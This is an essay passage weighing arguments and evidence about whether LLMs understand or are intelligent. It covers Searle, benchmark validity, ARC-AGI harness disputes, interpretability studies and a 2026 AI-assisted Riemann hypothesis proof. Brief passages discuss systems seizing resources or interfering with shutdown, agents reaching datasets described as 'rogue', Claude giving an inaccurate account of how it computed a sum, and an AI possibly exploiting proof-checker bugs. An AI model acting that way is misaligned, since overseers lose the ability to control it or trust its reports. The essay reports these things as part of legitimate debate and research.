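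| Can an employer leave one to work unchecked? | Hype critics: only on narrow tasks. Realists: on longer tasks every year | Yes |
| Will they keep improving as fast as in 2026? | Marcus: not fast enough to repay investors. Many realists: yes, or faster | Yes |
| Will they replace skilled workers? | Doctorow: they can't do the jobs, but bosses may sack people anyway. Many accelerationists: yes | Yes |
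| Will they pursue goals that nobody intended? | Safety researchers: quite possibly. Critics and accelerationists: mostly no | Yes |

The first four rows cover much of the public debate. A critic who says that an LLM only predicts tokens, or a realist who replies that it has passed the bar exam, is usually telling the other side something it already accepts.

Some of the remaining words in the other rows need the same treatment. Marcus expects LLMs to do badly on problems unlike their training examples, but the training text covers much of the internet, so two people could agree that a model solved a problem and disagree about whether the problem was unfamiliar. They can ban "unfamiliar" too, and ask whether the model still succeeds when someone changes the names or makes the problem longer than any it trained on. Critics and realists would often expect different results.

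The word "goal" is also suspect, since Andreessen denies that software has any. Without it, the question is whether a system carrying out a task will take money or computing power that nobody gave it, or interfere with attempts to switch it off. People still disagree about this, however many disputed words are banned. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect sufficiently capable systems to do such things. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute, an organisation for technologists interested in philosophy, is more hopeful. He argues that a model that has learned to predict human writing about right and wrong has already absorbed some human values.

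The dispute about work is different because the people in it can agree completely about what the machines can do, so proving that LLMs are intelligent, in any sense, would not settle it. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* sets out several positions. Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all human labour. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people would keep their jobs even if AI were better at everything, because limited chips and energy would make it worth using AI only where its advantage is greatest. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh accept the principle but warn that the resulting wages might be too low to live on.

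Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. The dispute between Marcus and Brundage is mostly factual, since they wrote ten tasks that judges can mark without deciding what intelligence is. Bender's dispute with a cautious realist is much more about words, since the realist can agree that training starts with predicting strings, that no chatbot is accountable for what it writes, and that fluent text fools people. Bender and Koller did make a factual prediction, that a system trained on text would eventually show that it didn't understand, but that prediction has done badly. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people should talk about these systems.

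### What depends on the word

A disagreement about a word can be serious. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". Two people may agree on exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner but disagree about whether it was torture. If their country counts it as torture, the interrogator may go to prison.

In 2013 the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell described arguments of this kind as "metalinguistic negotiation", in which speakers promote different ways of using a word while seeming to describe something. One of their examples is an argument over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The two sides disagree about whether "athlete" should include horses, which matters to them because the word brings honour, but they agree on how fast Secretariat ran.

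The label "intelligent" brings trust as well as honour. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent. Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search without checking it in effect treats it like a knowledgeable person. Most users treat LLMs this way in what Dennett called "friendly conversation", whereas experts try "aggressive probing" and are less impressed.

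The word can also affect who takes the blame. When a passenger sued Air Canada because its chatbot had given wrong advice about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. The meaning of "general intelligence" can also affect who gets money. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

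The meanings of such words change. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". At the time, a thinking machine was close to a contradiction in terms, and Rapaport cites a 1958 printing of a Merriam-Webster dictionary that still defined one kind of machine as unintelligent. The word "computer" had already changed its meaning from a person who calculates, as in Turing's 1936 paper, and by 1950 he had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. Rapaport thinks ordinary usage has now changed as Turing expected, but educated opinion has not.

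Bender rejects the term "intelligence" partly to stop that movement, and the advice she and Inie give writers is openly about which words to use. She also thinks the claim that LLMs understand is false, but that argument needs different support. If calling a chatbot intelligent makes patients trust it too much, that is a good reason to avoid the word in hospitals, but it is not evidence about how accurate the chatbot is. Conversely, realists sometimes prove that a model can do something difficult and then wrongly assume that everyone must call it intelligent, whatever the word suggests to the public.

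### What protesters mean by "AI"

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the word "AI" causes even more trouble. Vandals who attacked Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Posters at protests show killer robots and surveillance cameras, or give figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix separate three problems: people use "AI" for different things without noticing the switch, they disagree on what qualifies as AI, and the things that do qualify may have no common nature. Yet the word suggests sophistication and authority.

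Companies can exploit the ambiguity of "AI". In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said he expected the world to use far more fossil fuel within four or five years, but advised anyone who wanted a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mostly small predictive ones, whereas LLMs are driving the construction of data centres. Huang's argument works only if "AI" refers to LLMs in the first half and to these smaller programs in the second.

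They also object to describing AI as an agent. After OpenAI's agents reached datasets on the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they say, talk of "rogue" AI made a company's security failure look like a machine's odd behaviour. There is a real risk of obscuring the company's responsibility this way, but a safety researcher can say that a system acted on its own and still hold the company liable for releasing it, just as the owner of a dog that bites someone doesn't escape blame by pointing out that the dog decided to do it.

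Luccioni and LaCroix's boldest claim is that protest against "AI" as a single menace also helps the companies, which extends the charge that warnings are advertising. They argue for this by comparing such protest with earlier moral panics, and do not measure whether protests change what investors or the public believe. Some of the opposition they describe is also quite precise, such as San Francisco's moratorium on data centres, which are easy to identify whatever "AI" means.

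Their remedy, much like Chalmers's ban, is to name the exact tool. This would help a hospital, where "AI" that detects breast cancer might be an LLM or a far smaller program that uses much less energy. It would be less useful in the argument over LLMs, because both sides already know which tool they mean.

### The man in the room

Critics can reply that the dispute is about facts, because understanding is a real property that a system has or lacks regardless of what anyone calls it. The classic argument for this is Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

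In 1980 Searle was responding to claims about programs that could answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. A program could correctly answer that he didn't eat it, although the story didn't say so, and some researchers thought this showed understanding. Searle imagined himself in a room, handling such stories in Chinese by matching shapes with shapes. He would be doing everything the program does without understanding any of the stories, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the conclusion in its usual form, that syntax (the manipulation of symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (meaning).

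Searle also imagined answering questions in English, his own language. From outside, his English and Chinese answers look equally good, but he knows that he understands only the English. If he is right, this difference would remain even if everyone agreed to say that he "understands" Chinese.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say he would then contain a second system whose understanding he didn't share. Both the second system and the memorising sound strange. A network with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion sums for each token, or piece of a word, so a man doing one sum a second without sleep would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token. Most people picture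 a clerk with a few thick books, and that picture may be why they are confident that nothing in the room understands. This weakens the intuition, though it doesn't prove that the room understands anything.

Chalmers's test can help clarify what Searle has shown. If the difference between the two languages is what it feels like to follow them, the argument is about consciousness, which most people in the dispute over LLMs set aside. If the difference is that Searle connects English words with things he has experienced, such as hamburgers he has eaten, the argument is about grounding, and it matters what data a system trains on. Searle's defenders could say that the difference is neither of these, and that "understands" is one of the basic words without which people can't express a real disagreement. Chalmers allows for such words but thinks they are rare. The best reason to count "understands"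 as one of them is that everybody knows the difference between hearing a language they speak and hearing one they don't.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a similar argument about what the systems write. It argues that if understanding requires the LLM and its readers to converge on an interpretation, nobody can understand what an LLM writes. If it doesn't, the output may be intelligible, but it has only "ersatz meanings". The paper may be right that something is missing, but someone who bakes a good cake from a chatbot's recipe may not see what real meaning would have added. For that cook, the choice between "meaning" and "ersatz meaning" looks verbal.

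Queloz and Beckmann give a more practical reason to think that the question is "not merely a verbal dispute". They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The doctor could avoid the word "understands" and look at test scores, but a model can score 95% by using shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient. Its record on similar cases would be better evidence, but the doctor can't tell which cases are similar without knowing the disease. So the doctor needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how diseases cause symptoms or only on which words tend to appear together. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who draws this distinction has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

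They are right that the distinction is indispensable, but Chalmers could accept everything the doctor needs to ask. The doctor's question can be asked without the word Chalmers bans, so it is a factual question. It has an answer for each model and each kind of case, and researchers can look for those answers without first agreeing on what counts as understanding.

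## What tests and the study of model internals can show

A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis might first look up the model's scores on medical exams. How much those scores help depends on the exams' construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and an LLM's "reasoning" can't be observed directly either.

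### Passing, failing and having the ability

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists examine 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure (construct validity), and only 16% included error margins or statistical tests for comparing results. Fewer than 10% tested models on a complete real-world task.

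A test can mislead even if nobody does anything wrong. One of the review's examples is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles large, awkward numbers, which are difficult for LLMs.

The model may also have seen the questions before. Exam papers and their answers end up on the internet, and 38% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. When test items leak into training data, researchers call it contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), reports a possible sign of it. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, whose questions had had more time to leak. People did better on the 2025 exam, so its questions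 were probably no harder. This is only a hint, because questions that are easy for students may still be hard for LLMs.

Failed tests can mislead too. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe an experiment in which researchers used to put a treat in a container, move the container behind a screen, leave the treat there and show a dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that they lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things out of sight. Later work found that the container was distracting the dogs, and other tests suggest that they do have the ability.

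LLMs have had similar trouble with arithmetic. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so the model receives a sum like 100100100 + 999999 in chunks that don't line up by place value. When researchers reduced this misalignment, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

An animal can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, just as a dog can fail despite having it. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s, seemed to do sums but was responding to his owner's unintentional cues.

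### Two observers and five passes

Bayes' theorem says how far a pass should move someone. Let *I* mean "the system is intelligent", in whatever sense people have agreed on. Then:

P(*I* | pass) = P(pass | *I*) · P(*I*) / [P(pass | *I*) · P(*I*) + P(pass | not *I*) · P(not *I*)]

Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is intelligent, and agree that an intelligent system would pass a certain test with probability 0.9. Ana thinks an unintelligent system would pass with probability 0.1. Ben has read about Clever Hans and puts that probability at 0.85.

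After the system passes once, Ana's probability that it is intelligent is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Ben's is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or 51%. After five independent passes, Ana's is above 99.9% and Ben's is 57%. Ben would need 39 passes in a row to become as confident as Ana was after one.

Neither of them is mistaken. They saw the same results, had the same starting point and expect the same of an intelligent system, so they disagree only about what mere imitation can do. More scores of the same kind won't settle that disagreement quickly, and may not help at all. The calculation assumes that the five passes are independent, but if the same leaked material explains all of them, they provide little more evidence than one pass would.

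A better test would persuade Ben to lower his 0.85 estimate of the chance that imitation would pass. Testers can write questions after a model's training ends, change the details that a memorised answer would depend on, or make a problem longer than any published example. If Ben agrees beforehand that imitation would pass the new test only one time in ten, a pass will change his view as much as it changes Ana's.

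### Exams written for people

There is good reason to think that imitation goes further in machines than in people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why short exams work on people. They work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. A student who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error.

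Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they hold the correct interpretation. It rules out only the ways in which people misunderstand the concept. If an LLM can misunderstand it in other ways, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call such an error a potemkin, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

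"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They were then asked to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o's attempt to rhyme "out" with "soft" comes from this study. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models got about 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong and misclassified roughly 27% of the examples. The paper reports the classification result as 55%, on a scale where 100% is equivalent to guessing.

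Those numbers would be easier to interpret alongside human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples rather than scores. Teachers know plenty of students who can recite the definition of a sunk cost but not recognise one. The study partly addresses this objection by also requiring models to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Their later performance was only modestly better under this stricter requirement.

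The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and their results varied. In a further experiment, each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was valid. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But o3-mini did badly on another test of self-consistency, so reasoning had not removed the inconsistency.

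These findings mainly weaken the argument that a model which passes the bar exam must understand law as a lawyer does, and have much less bearing on claims about work a model has actually done. If an agent repairs a program and the program then runs, people can see that the repair worked without inferring it from the agent's ability to give a definition.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues wanted a test that was hard to memorise and whose difficulty they could raise in small steps, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own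 agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of counters, and in Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each tested alongside a "reasoning" version that writes out long working before it answers. The standard versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on harder ones. Accuracy fell to zero for both once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning versions began to write less working, although they were well short of their length limit. They did no better when they were given the algorithm and asked only to carry it out.

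In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This suggests that familiarity with the puzzle mattered. The team suspects that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Lawsen says Claude mostly wrote. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had given models zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen also argued that models either could not write out very long answers or cut them short. One wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly,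 though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Apple's revised version drops the impossible crossings and every Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. It answers the objection about length well. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the 64,000 available to Claude and DeepSeek's models. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came long before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to save space. But with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and saving space doesn't explain illegal moves.

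Larger puzzles seem to have made each move harder to get right, so LeCun's argument that small errors add up doesn't seem enough to explain these failures. A model that slipped at random about once every 40 moves, whatever the size of the puzzle, would finish a 31-move puzzle without a mistake less than half the time, but Claude nearly always finished one.

Lawsen's program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues add that a teacher doesn't let students use software in an exam on integration, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the students understand. The comparison is fair if the question is what the network can do unaided, but realists usually judge the network together with its tools.

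The collapse also turned out to be avoidable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move in each fresh prompt, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The researchers designed the procedure that stopped errors from spreading, so the result doesn't show that a model would have found it on its own.

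The Apple result is still evidence that early-2025 models were unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures without tools. That counts against the view that their written working was dependable general reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about whether they understood the puzzle, since most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere if they had to dictate a 1,023-move solution.

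### A criterion fixed in advance

The software engineer François Chollet has tried to set a test before machines could pass it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence. According to ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, his reason was that developers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for how much practice a system needed to succeed.

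Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, but not on the hidden puzzles used to score it.

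Chollet's team replaced the test with a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* recommended it as a better measure of progress towards AGI than any other. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, puts the solver in simple games without explaining the rules or how to win. Soon afterwards, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* reported scores below 1% for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap closed within months, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

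| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0% (2020). GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3: 75.7% to 87.5% (December 2024). GPT-6.2: 98.5% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3: 3%. Best competition entry: 24% (2025) | GPT-5.6: 92.5% (July 2026). GPT-6.2: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | GPT-5.5: 0.43%. Claude Opus 4.7: 0.18% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026). GPT-6.2: 100% (November 2026) |

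The last row mixes results from two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features and also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widespread comparisons of this 99.9% with the 7.8% of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the second harness only for Astra. GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on the second harness, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

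OpenAI had complained about this before Astra, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Chollet sensibly allows testers to use general settings that any customer can turn on, but not a harness built for the benchmark, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Wiping out a model's reasoning after every move looks rather like the container that distracted the dogs. Still, 62.7% under the stricter conditions would have astonished people in March.

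ARC Prize also compared the models with about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. In the favourable harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. The foundation had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, but says it was wrong about frontier models. Astra also wrote itself notes in a compact code it had invented, recording where objects were and what each control did. It could keep track of a long sequence of moves, which the models in the Apple study could not, even though nobody had explained the rules to it.

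This is strong evidence for a limited kind of generality, and it makes Marcus's claim that networks do badly on unfamiliar problems much harder to defend. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The machine's best run also cost $18,817, which is more than $139 a game, since the hidden set contains only some of the benchmark's 135 games. Human players received roughly $13 a game.

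Chollet's own definition raises a further doubt. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the practice it had before. A commenter on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge claims that companies beat such tests by building large collections of similar games to train on. If so, part of the models' skill comes from that training, and only the companies know how much.

### When a criterion falls

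The same commenter wrote that even a score of 100% would "still be irrelevant". People in AI have complained for decades about this sort of response, which is known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described in 1979 how critics stopped counting a task as thinking once a machine could do it, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

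A critic says a task requires real intelligence, a machine performs it, and the critic names another task. On one reading, this is evasion, because the critic would accept no result as evidence of intelligence and so isn't basing their confidence on results.

On the other reading, the critic has learned that the task requires less intelligence than it seemed to. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, and his earlier guess was no reason to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

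Both readings can be partly right. A third observer, Chloe, might think it equally likely that Ana or Ben is right about how easily an imitator passes the test. Like them, she starts at 50% on whether the system is intelligent. After one pass, that rises to 65%. But the probability that Ben is right, and that passing is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence than Ana believes, also rises, from 50% to 64%.

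Chloe can't attribute a pass entirely to weaknesses in the test. If a failure would have made someone less confident that a system was intelligent, a pass must make that person more confident, because the beliefs that would follow each result, weighted by how likely the result is, have to average out to the starting belief. According to the post about o3, failing ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system isn't AGI, while passing doesn't show that it is. These claims are consistent. For example, someone who thinks an AGI would certainly pass, and that an imitator would pass 85% of the time, goes from 50% to zero after a failure and to 54% after a pass. Because a pass raises confidence slightly, the commenter who called a perfect score irrelevant can't also treat failures as evidence.

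ARC Prize has handled this fairly well. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has since called the results a major milestone. Critics of chess computers had another advantage, however, because they could say exactly how Deep Blue won, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. To make the same kind of reply about an LLM, a critic needs to know how it got its answers.

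### A board inside the network

Researchers can look for this in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. The current argument started with experiments that used a board game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", with no information about the board or the discs' colours, and the network learned to predict the next move. After training, almost every move it predicted was legal. This held even for openings that Li and colleagues had removed from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

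They then trained probes, which are small separate networks trained to read a particular fact from the activations. The probes identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate under 2%. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position.

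Simple probes, which look only for a straight-line relationship, had failed in this experiment. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they failed because the network recorded discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which makes sense for a system that predicts both players' moves. Simple probes that looked for "mine" and "yours" worked.

Othello-GPT is close to a real version of the octopus thought experiment. It received only sequences of moves and still built something that works like a board. This counts against the claim that trying to recover what lies behind a text from its form alone is hopeless, and against the view that language models stitch sequences together without any model of what produced them.

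A critic can reply that Othello has only 64 squares and perfect rules, whereas language is about everything. The critic can also agree with Nissani that the network's board isn't *about* discs, because any other game with the same structure would have produced the same numbers. Both replies are sound. The experiment shows that a network can learn structure from form, but not whether structure is enough for meaning.

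### Rabbits and sums

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with one of the company's products, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified copy of the network out of "features", components that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. They traced how features affect one another in producing an answer, then checked the results by switching features on and off in the original model.

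In one test, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line in "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly up to "green". So Claude had picked the rhyme first and written towards it, although it still produced its output one token at a time.

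Claude added 36 and 59 by running two processes in parallel. One estimated the answer's rough size, and the other worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the textbook method of carrying the one instead.

The couplet is evidence against the idea that a system which predicts the next word cannot look further ahead. The sum partly supports both sides, because the model calculated the answer rather than looking it up, but its explanation of how it calculated was imitation in the sense that critics mean. That is a reason to be careful with models' descriptions of their own thinking, including those they write when a tester asks them to show their working.

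Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts captured only part of what the network did. The published cases are the successes, so they show that Claude sometimes plans but not how often. They also don't show whether it understands what a rabbit is.

### Kepler without Newton

The most interesting contrary evidence comes from work on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

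Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned the law of gravity, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit those predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass. The real law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The same search easily recovered this law from a comparison system that had access to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

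Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often produced one with the wrong discs but the same legal moves. It had kept as much of the board as it needed for its original task. They also note that other researchers who looked inside Othello-GPT found something like a "bag of heuristics" rather than one coherent model.

This qualifies Li's result but doesn't overturn it. In the paper's own figures, a network that had first learned to predict Othello moves could then learn to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network trained from scratch. The first network had evidently learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves.

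Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs whose training data must have included Newton's law many times: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, and most of the answers were poor. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the models' knowledge of gravity had a weak hold on what they wrote. But the test covered only five solar systems, and a physics student might not have guessed that the numbers were forces either.

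The orbit network also failed for a more ordinary reason. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had no good map of space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned how the bins were arranged only roughly, and no system could work out a law that depends on distance if it lacked reliable distances.

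Liu and colleagues fed the network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. The new network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the last few positions, it developed internal representations of force. Under Newton's laws, the two most recent positions are enough to determine the next, while fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the orbit.

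Vafa's experiment therefore shows that accurate predictions alone don't prove a network has found the laws behind them. It doesn't rule out networks of this kind finding such laws, since a modified one did. Critics can fairly add that the people who shortened the window already knew which law they hoped to see.

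## How each side read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The orbit researchers knew they were looking for Newton's law, but nobody knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look like, although mathematicians had wanted one since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. Critics and realists had both discussed the problem beforehand, so their reactions are a useful test of how a striking result affects people's beliefs.

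### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easy version. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to *n* would be the sum of these chances from 2 to *n*. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes never differs from this total by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, the total is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √*n* is 1,000.

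Alpöge started from a related problem that mathematicians had already solved. Sergei Stepanov had found an elementary proof of a version of the hypothesis for number systems called function fields. To show that a curve can have only so many points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of them. The total number of zeros, counting repeats, can't exceed the function's degree, so if each point counts as at least *m* zeros, there can be at most degree/*m* points.

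Counting repeated zeros involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then steering the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* links, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought it would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

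The two also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. Alpöge released everything in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and it came to about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
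2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two separate programs had confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something easier.
4. Several independently written checkers had accepted the raw proof.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of those checkers went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. Aaronson, who bet that the proof would stand, had pointed out that an AI might exploit a bug in Lean like those that once allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Two of the checkers guard against this, because they have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

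### The parrot joke

Aaronson's title was a joke at the critics' expense, but so many readers took it literally and scolded him for belittling LLMs that he added a note saying it was ironic.

The joke does undermine one part of the 2021 description. A system that stitched symbols together "haphazardly" would not produce over a million linked declarations that lead to a famous theorem. Adding a checker would not fix the description, because Lean only rules out invalid steps. Something still has to choose among the valid steps, and countless valid steps lead nowhere.

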